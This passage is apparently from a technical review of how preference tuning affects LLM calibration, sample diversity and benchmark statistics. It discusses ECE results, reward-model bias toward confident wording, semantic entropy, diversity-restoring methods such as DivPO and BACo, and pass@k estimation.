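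Retraining is another option. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most preference-tuned models are in a "calibratable" regime, where further fine-tuning on domain knowledge can restore calibration without reducing performance. If that fine-tuning pushes accuracy too far, the model moves into a regime where accuracy and calibration conflict. Temperature scaling is still common, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), probably because it needs only one number and some labelled questions.

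### Recent models

The pattern in the GPT-4 plots still holds for newer open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters to measure confidence. It tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

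| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
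| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Tuning alone raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. Within each family, the larger tuned model was better calibrated. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is close to the worst possible result, since a model with 58% accuracy that was always certain of its top answer would have an ECE of 0.42. (The paper describes pooling the confidences for all four options, but an always-certain model would then score only 0.21, so the figures seem to come from the top answer alone.)

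The main alternative to reading token probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found poor calibration when they asked for percentages, with an average ECE of 0.61 for tuned models using the chat template and 0.39 for base models. Their test was harder because they showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely that option was to be correct. A model that answered 100% every time would score 0.75, and the tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71.

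They also found that the average stated confidence rose by 18 percentage points when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. They therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which lowered ECE. But three of every four answers in this test were wrong, so any change that reduced confidence in every answer would have lowered ECE. AUROC would show whether the change also helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

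The calibration of stated confidence in leading commercial models ranges from good to very poor. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 of these models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question, so overconfidence isn't an inevitable result of post-training.

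Newer models show a similar spread. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents and found that GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. These studies include no base models for comparison, and developers may train models directly to state well-calibrated confidence, so we can infer little about the underlying token probabilities from a good score.

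### Rewards for sounding sure

Overconfident wording can come from the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended random confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the response was bad. Models trained with PPO or DPO accordingly gave mostly high confidence scores on a commonsense quiz, while their SFT predecessors used more of the scale.

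The bias may be more against hedging than in favour of emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The paper also found that models still produced expressions of certainty more often than hedges at the maximum temperature. Temperature scaling can correct the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer without making the model more likely to write "I'm not sure".

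Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One retrains the reward model on copies of the same response, so that it prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

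where r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9, and one that scores 1 below loses 0.8.

This second repair also lowered ECE, but it doesn't directly reward calibration. The adjustment is linear in s, so the expected reward is highest when the model states full confidence in responses likely to beat the average and zero confidence in the rest. Stating 70% therefore doesn't maximize the expected reward for a model with a 70% chance of being right. It would with a reward based on the Brier score, because the expected squared error is lowest at the true probability.

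### When all the samples agree

Disagreement among samples can also be used to detect errors, without token probabilities or a stated confidence. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy of the group sizes. Ten samples that split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 have a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats, while ten that all agree have an entropy of zero, which should indicate high confidence.

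*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) shows how tuning can undermine this. Liu drew ten answers at T = 1 from the tuned Qwen3-14B for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. Grouping the answers by embedding similarity instead raised the share to 79%.

These shares depend heavily on how Liu measured them. The 40% figure comes from overlap between pairs of adjacent letters, so it reflects wording more than meaning. Liu also used a stricter method that groups two answers only if each logically implies the other. On a 200-question subset, 6% to 9% of questions had a single cluster under this method, compared with 28.5% under letter overlap. Liu argues that the stricter method separates answers that differ only in supporting detail, which is plausible. But the paper also reports that the letter-overlap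 share rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. Raising the threshold can only split clusters, so at least some of those figures must be wrong.

The 40-token limit on answers also affects the letter-overlap share. On 50 questions, the share fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. The base model's share stayed near zero at every limit.

Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a test with 50 questions and five samples each, the share fell from 62% at T = 0.3 to 38% at T = 1.5. In a test with 200 questions and ten samples each, setting top-p to 0.9 raised the share from 28.5% to 33.5%.

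On the single-cluster questions, semantic entropy gives every answer a score of zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. Liu computed the average entropy of the next-token distributions from a single greedy answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.603. Token probabilities can reveal alternatives that a small sample misses. An answer with a 5% probability has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, but it still adds to the entropy at the token where the answers diverge.

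An AUROC of 0.603 is weak, though. Over all 790 questions, token entropy reached 0.599 and semantic entropy based on letter overlap reached 0.548. On the questions with several clusters, semantic entropy still reached only 0.572. The implication-based version scored about 0.51 on its subset, although it rarely put all of a question's samples in one cluster. Agreement among samples therefore can't be the only reason error detection failed. TruthfulQA's questions have popular false answers, and a model may give such an answer with high probability whatever its tuning. Liu compared how varied the base and tuned models' answers were, but that doesn't show that disagreement would have detected the base model's errors.

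Token entropy worked better on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of up to 0.724. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Keeping the shortest half instead raised it to 96.0%, because long answers were more often wrong, but length was almost useless on TruthfulQA.

### Training stages and model families

Liu repeated the measurement on 200 TruthfulQA questions for other models, including two families with public checkpoints from several training stages. All these figures are based on letter overlap.

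| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Same, after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Same, after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Same, after SFT (Tülu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Same, after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
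| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr family, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions, and SFT reduced the average number of clusters about as much as DPO did. In Tülu 3, the number rose again after SFT. Qwen3-14B shows by far the largest effect, but it has no public SFT checkpoint, so nobody outside Alibaba can tell which stage caused it.

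The effect of DPO is clearer in token entropy. In the Zephyr family, entropy fell from 1.175 nats per token in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. Because the final model kept 66% of the base model's entropy, Liu recommends token entropy as a signal when samples agree.

The differences between model families matter more in practice. Checking whether samples disagree could work reasonably well with one tuned model and fail on more than a quarter of questions with another. Liu suggests drawing ten samples per question on a set of questions and distrusting the method if more than 5% of the questions produce a single cluster. That share depends heavily on answer length and clustering method, so the 5% threshold makes sense only under Liu's settings.

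### Working without token probabilities

Many commercial APIs no longer return token probabilities. Without them, users can't compute token entropy, directly read a model's confidence in each multiple-choice answer, or apply adaptive temperature scaling. They can still ask the model to state its confidence or estimate probabilities by sampling.

Sampling is a poor substitute when a model nearly always gives the same answer. After ten identical answers, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a different answer is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 identical answers per question. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because it raises each answer's observed share to the power 1/T, and the share of an answer that never appeared stays zero at any positive temperature.

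## Variety across samples, and ways to restore it

Users sometimes need a model's samples to vary, for example to get ten different story ideas or to choose game moves that an opponent can't predict. Tuned models usually do worse at this than base models. Some of the measured loss of variety is harmless, because training removes poor answers and often fits several good ones into a single longer response. But this doesn't explain the loss on tasks such as random choice. Raising the temperature mostly varies the wording. Changing the prompt or the training objective, or decoding with a base model, can do more, though each has drawbacks.

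### Wording, content and repetition across prompts

Responses can vary in wording while staying alike in content, as Olmo 3's stories did. Measured variety also depends on whether a researcher compares responses to the same prompt or to different ones. A model that gives one fixed answer to each question shows no variety on the first comparison, but its answers still vary across prompts because the questions differ.

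In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by PPO at β = 0.05. They drew 16 summaries at T = 1 for each of 500 posts, then measured variety among the 16 summaries of each post and, separately, among a set containing one summary from every post. They scored variety in three ways, by counting distinct sequences of one to five words, by measuring the distance between sentence embeddings, and by using a separate model to check how often outputs contradicted each other.

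Within a prompt, RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and content but made no meaningful difference to contradictions. A parallel experiment with OPT, an older Meta model family, gave these scores at 6.7 billion parameters:

| Score (higher means more varied) | Within a prompt, SFT | Within a prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
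| Content | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Almost all the variety within a prompt disappeared, with no loss of variety across prompts. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, did lose some variety across prompts, as its score for variety of wording fell from 0.86 to 0.69, and LLaMA lost a little. Kirk and colleagues present the LLaMA result as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can make a model write in one style whatever the input, but judging by the OPT figures, this seems to depend on the model.

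With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models also beat the SFT models on Reddit posts and on news articles, though neither had seen news articles in training. In a separate test of instruction following, RLHF's advantage held up best on multi-step requests unlike the training data.

The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures don't suit long outputs. Another possible reason is that the SFT model in that test had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so it may already have copied a narrowed distribution.

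In tests on the summarization task with β from 0.01 to 1, larger values gave less variety within a prompt and worse summaries, although the formula for the RLHF optimum would normally predict more variety. Training had probably stopped well short of the optimum, so β is not a dependable control for variety in practice.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require varied outputs. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three were stages of Tülu 3 (after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

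In the first test, each model gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, with a mild lean towards 7. The tuned models deviated from uniform roughly ten times as much or more, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. Every 70B model was less uniform than its 8B counterpart.

When asked for ten numbers in one response, the tuned models used the numbers more evenly, but mainly because they avoided repeats. A random sequence of this kind contains about three repeats on average and has none only about 0.15% of the time. Every tuned model most often produced no repeats, while the base models most often produced three, as a random process does.

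Predictable players are easier to beat in games such as rock paper scissors, where the safest strategy is to choose at random. In West and Potts's tests, the opponent knew the model's move probabilities and always countered its most likely move. If a model plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, this opponent plays paper and wins 25 percentage points more often than it loses. The models also played hide and seek, in which choosing uniformly at random would evade the seeker six times out of seven. The scores below are the model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

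| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

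SFT and DPO both worsened the models' scores, SFT more in hide and seek and DPO more in rock paper scissors, while RLVR changed each score by about 5 points or less. In rock paper scissors, the tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The scores measure how exploitable the models are, not how often they would lose in practice, because real opponents rarely see a model's probabilities. West and Potts add that this predictability may be good for safety, since unpredictable strategies are useful for competition and deception.

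For creative writing, people made 720 comparisons of four-line poems by three of the 70B models, each of which wrote five poems on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic but never the one judged most pleasant, and it won on overall preference for one topic. Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on preferences would probably favour pleasant poems over original ones.

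Four contests is a small sample, and the design may have favored the base model. Two-thirds of the poems in each contest came from tuned models with a similar style, so a base model's poem would stand out. Still, the similarity is easy to see. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", and three of its five about coffee open with the same line.

### Similarity between models

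Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models adds less variety than it would if each model repeated itself in its own way. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and sampled 50 responses to each from 25 models, at T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then computed the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts.

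In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models still had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average.

Jiang and colleagues use a top-p of 0.9, which removes every alternative wherever a model gives its top token at least 90% probability, though they describe their settings as highly random. Their main comparison also doesn't pair tuned models with their base versions, and they leave open whether the cause is pre-training data, preference training or models learning from each other's outputs.

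Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) confirmed the measurement with newer models but disputed its meaning in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which has the same lead author as the critique of min-p. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805. They object to the original study's reference point, a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests, because any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher than that.

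They therefore searched the original study's responses for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% above 0.8 in a test with min-p, which is two to three times as high. The effect is therefore smaller than it first appeared, but still present. The ratio is uncertain because the original charts seem to show the average similarity of whole sets of responses, not the similarity of individual pairs.

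Reading the responses gives a clearer answer than embeddings do. Jiang and colleagues had described metaphors about time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label every metaphor, 80.5% of the new responses compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. Among 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the responses were, if anything, more concentrated than it suggested. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so responses to other requests should be more varied.

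Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might do so nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

### Several answers in one response

A narrower set of responses can contain just as much information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning mostly removes unhelpful answers and combines the rest into one response. Their title contrasts a model that expresses different views in different samples with one that covers the reasonable range of views, the "Overton window", in every sample.

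One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five samples per question at T = 0.5. On the contested questions, average vocabulary overlap between samples rose from 0.17 to 0.36 with tuning, and average length rose from 37 words to 412. The base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the chat model more often presented both sides.

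On the open-ended questions, they looked for useful material that the chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated how much of each base response the chat model's answer covered and how helpful the base response was. Base responses with a lot of material that the chat model's answer left out tended to be unhelpful. For example, one base response to a question about cold medicine was a fragment of computer data. However, GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, so its ratings may undervalue unusual answers.

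Lake and colleagues also prompted the base model to write responses that were nearly as similar to the chat model's responses as those were to each other. But their most successful prompt included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, so the result shows that the base model can write such answers, but not that it would often choose their content without being given it.

The newer metaphor data contain a clear example of gathering. Of Schaeffer and colleagues' 750 responses about time, 132 listed several metaphors as options, and most of the rarer metaphors appeared only in those lists. Across all 750 responses, the variety was equivalent to 6.2 equally common metaphors, compared with 1.9 among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor. A program that needs one metaphor per call therefore gets less variety than the full sample suggests, although a reader who sees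 one of the lists gets more.

Lake and colleagues' account fits advice and contested questions, where a good answer can include several options. It doesn't fit requests for a random number, a game move or a character's name, because a response that lists all the possibilities fails the task. It also doesn't fit long stories, because one response can't easily hold several of them. Removing poor answers explains only part of the loss of diversity, even where quality is easy to check. In Olmo 3, well over half of the loss on mathematics remained when only correct answers were compared, though hardly any did on a programming test.

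### What a higher temperature restores

Temperature ought to work best when a single token determines the answer, as with a number from 0 to 10. Suppose a tuned model gives 7 a probability of 90%, each of the other ten numbers 0.99%, and the remaining 31,989 tokens in its vocabulary a combined 0.1%.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an invalid token | 0.1% | 19% | 74% | 97% |
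| Share of 7 among valid answers | 90% | 67% | 49% | 31% |

With a uniform choice, 7 would make up 9% of answers. Most of the output becomes invalid long before 7's share of the valid answers gets close to that.

West and Potts found the same problem in real models. For each tuned 8B model, they tried temperatures from 1 to 3 and picked the lowest at which its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. All the tuned models were still further from uniform than the base model. The extra entropy came largely from tokens outside the range of valid answers.

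Someone who controls the decoder can block every token except the eleven numbers. In the example, 7 would then have a probability of 13.6% at T = 10, and each other number 8.6%. But this works only because the numbers should be equally likely. A very high temperature makes any set of options almost equally likely, so it would also turn a 70–30 choice into nearly 50–50.

In longer text, raising the temperature adds new wording more readily than new content. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, ran tuned Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models at a range of temperatures and plotted variety against quality. They summarized each curve by the area under it, which is larger when a method adds variety with little loss of quality. The tuned models scored 0.269 for variety in wording but only 0.104 for variety in meaning. Even the wording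 score is inflated, because high temperatures produced long, poor text that scores as varied on word-based measures. On grade-school mathematics, raising the temperature reduced accuracy without adding meaningful variety.

Min-p doesn't avoid the problem either. *Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p at T = 2, and 81% of the similarities still exceeded 0.7. Cutting off low-probability tokens lets a model run at a higher temperature, but it can't produce ideas that the model gives almost no probability.

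### Asking for different answers

Changing the prompt doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it still works where a provider has removed the temperature setting. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, the effective number of dimensions spanned by a model's embeddings rose from 17.4 to 28.9.

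It was less certain that the variety of ideas increased. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses Claude could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the number of responses Claude could not classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't establish whether the metaphors were any good.

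Another approach is to request several answers in one response, so that the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, the user also requests a probability for each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program then draws one at random using those probabilities. The random choice happens outside the model, which helps because tuned models can often describe a distribution that they can't sample from.

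The probabilities themselves may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared prompts on simple questions with many valid answers and measured what percentage of those answers the model's list covered. A single answer covered 6.1%.

| Instruction | Llama 8B, up to 10 answers | Llama 8B, up to 100 | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-4o, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers, in the user's prompt | 48.0% | 92.4% | 48.2% | 92.8% |
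| Same, with probabilities | 48.0% | 93.8% | 46.6% | 87.2% |
| Ask for all answers, in the system prompt | 43.4% | 83.0% | 43.8% | 76.3% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt, in the system prompt | 44.1% | 89.3% | 44.5% | 77.6% |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain. Also asking for probabilities helped Llama somewhat but made GPT-4o worse when the instruction was in the user's prompt. Moving the instruction to the user's prompt usually had a larger effect than asking for probabilities. Lists suit short answers better than long ones, since five full stories in one response use five times as many tokens as one story and leave less room for each.

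### Changing the training objective

Training can make variety the default, so users don't have to ask for it. Soft Preference Learning is Slocum and colleagues' method of giving the entropy part of the KL penalty a separate weight, α. Training then maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r(y) + α H(π) + β Σ_y π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y) / α)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary RLHF optimum. Raising α above β gives the same optimum with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses, which an ordinary decoder can't do.

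Solving the optimum for the reward and putting the result into the preference model gives a version of the DPO loss:

−ln σ(α ln(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − β ln(π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)))

The only change from ordinary DPO is the separate coefficient, so training takes about as much compute. The method reduced quality less than raising the token-level temperature did, but it has a limit because an exponent below 1 on π_ref also narrows the reference model's probability gap between fluent text and nonsense. Like ordinary DPO, it can also overfit unanimous preferences.

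Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes how training pairs are chosen. The trainer samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them for quality and rarity. It then picks a rare response from among the good ones as the preferred example and a common response from among the poor ones as the rejected example. If most stories in the pool name the doctor Amelia, a good story with another name becomes the preferred example. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) classes DivPO as diversity-aware filtering, alongside methods that reward novelty directly or give unusual answers more weight in the loss.

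DivPO should also weaken DPO's squeezing effect, because the responses it rejects are common. But the results depend on how the trainer measures rarity, since a score based on unusual words would reward odd phrasing rather than new ideas.

DivPO still relies on a quality score to separate good responses from poor ones. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and found that reward models agreed with the average rating much less among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, since any correlation weakens when the scores being compared are close together. Still, a small β turns arbitrary differences in reward between equally good answers into near-certain choices. Treating all responses above a quality threshold as good enough would limit this effect.

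More variety isn't always an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares models' variety with that of a target distribution and finds that some models vary too much. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could bring variety closer to the target whether a model varied too much or too little. This complicates the evidence that SFT causes most of the narrowing, and suggests that the variety of the training examples matters more than the method.

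### Decoding with a base model

A base model still has much of the variety that tuning removed. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and grouped those with the same meaning. The base model averaged 8.13 groups and the tuned model 2.58, but a reward model scored the base model's responses at 1.28 for quality and the tuned model's at 7.62. The team designed BACo to combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's quality by choosing which model generates each word.

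Their best version works as follows:

1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
2. If the tuned model's top choice is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
3. Otherwise, the base model writes the next token if its own top probability is below a threshold, and the tuned model writes it if not.
4. The models can switch only between words, because they may split words into tokens differently.

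When the threshold is higher, the base model generates more of the text. The base model contributes most near the start of a response, which is where tuning narrows the distribution most.

BACo scored 0.360 for variety in meaning, compared with 0.247 for nudging, the best competing method, and 0.104 for tuned models. Pairing two tuned models gained almost nothing, which supports the idea that the variety comes from the base model. On the NoveltyBench test, a router that switched at random scored 0.409 for variety in meaning, close to the best router's 0.452, so the switching rule may matter less than including a base model.

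Four expert annotators also preferred BACo. On NoveltyBench prompts, they judged its responses more varied than the tuned model's 79% of the time and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83. The quality gap is suspicious because the reward model had scored the two about equally, at 5.85 and 5.93. In the earlier test, the tuned model had scored 7.62 at its default settings. If the researchers raised its temperature to match BACo's reward score, the annotators may have been comparing BACo with text that the higher temperature had damaged. The two tests used different prompts, so this isn't certain.

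BACo made a smaller difference on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, where most responses remained quite similar. At matched quality with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 15% of BACo's generations fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

The method needs the weights of both models and enough memory to run them together, so it can't be used with most commercial models. At high thresholds, responses often stop early because one model ends the text before the other has finished. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting these short responses by length and restarting. They also warn that increasing variety can increase harmful output, and they recommend content filters because the base model hasn't had the tuned model's safety training.

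## Evaluations that sample a model

A benchmark score can be the share of questions a model gets right with greedy decoding, the average share it gets right when sampled at the settings people use, or the share it gets right at least once in k attempts. Preference fine-tuning can change these three numbers by different amounts, so a comparison between models depends on which number the evaluator estimates.

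*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Ten karate classes cost $60, and the model has to say how many a boy can miss before the cost per class attended exceeds $10. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 4, with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The question adds a full point to a greedy score but only about a tenth of a point to an average score. The greedy answer was also right by luck, because the model subtracted the $6 price of a class from 10.

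*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how often four tuned models solved each question at 16 to 38 temperatures, usually with 1,500 samples at each. For nearly every question, either the model always solved it at T = 0 and solved it less often as the temperature rose, or the model never solved it at T = 0, did best at some higher temperature and then got worse. Many questions of the second kind were fairly easy, and a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer.

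### Pass@k and its estimator

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, and using the observed share of correct samples instead gives a figure that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. That paper's unbiased estimator uses n samples, with n at least as large as k, of which c are correct:

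pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. If 3 of 10 samples are correct, 35 of the 120 possible three-sample subsets contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. Using the sample success rate of 30% in the first formula gives 65.7%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these subset-based estimates over its tasks.

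A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Only one of the 120 subsets is entirely correct, so pass^3 is 0.8%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimator. The samples must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. The paper criticizes evaluators who count test cases run on a single program as separate attempts.

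The choice of k can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. One system solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another with 5%, 10% and 25%. The first leads by 53% to 13% at k = 1, but the second leads by 84% to 67% at k = 20. A base model can also overtake its tuned version as k increases. This matters for best-of-n selection.

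The best temperature also depends on k. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each k and found that it beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Choosing one temperature for each k recovered much of that gain.

### Variance between and within questions

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. Another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population and separates the two sources:

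Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of samples per question. Var(x) is the variance of the model's success rate across questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance between samples of the same question. When answers are scored right or wrong, a question with success rate x has σ² = x(1 − x).

Repeated sampling reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

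Sharpening lowers that limit. Suppose two models both average 60%. The broad model solves half the questions with probability 80% and the other half with probability 40%. The sharpened model solves 60% of the questions with probability 98% and the rest with probability 3%. With 200 questions, the figures are:

| | Broad model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions | 0.040 | 0.217 |
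| Average variance within a question | 0.200 | 0.023 |
| Standard error, 1 sample per question | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error, 10 samples per question | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Standard error, unlimited samples | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |

The two variances add up to 0.24 for both models, because their sum depends only on the average score. Sharpening shifts variance from within questions, where resampling can reduce it, to between questions, where only adding questions can. Drawing one sample from each of 2,000 different questions, instead of ten from each of 200, would give a standard error of 1.1 points for either model.

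The sharpened model's answers are stable, but many are wrong. On each question it solves 3% of the time, it has a 74% chance of failing all ten attempts. Repeated runs would produce very similar scores, but this would show only that the model is consistent.

Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Unlimited repetition would divide the variance by 1.34 for the median model, and by 1.05 to 1.71 across all 16. These figures are much closer to the 1.1 given above for the sharpened model than to the 6 for the broad one. Repetition could narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%, and 12 of 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard remained statistically indistinguishable. Sharpening may not be the only reason repetition helps so little, since a model's results also vary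 little between runs on problems that are very easy or very hard for it.

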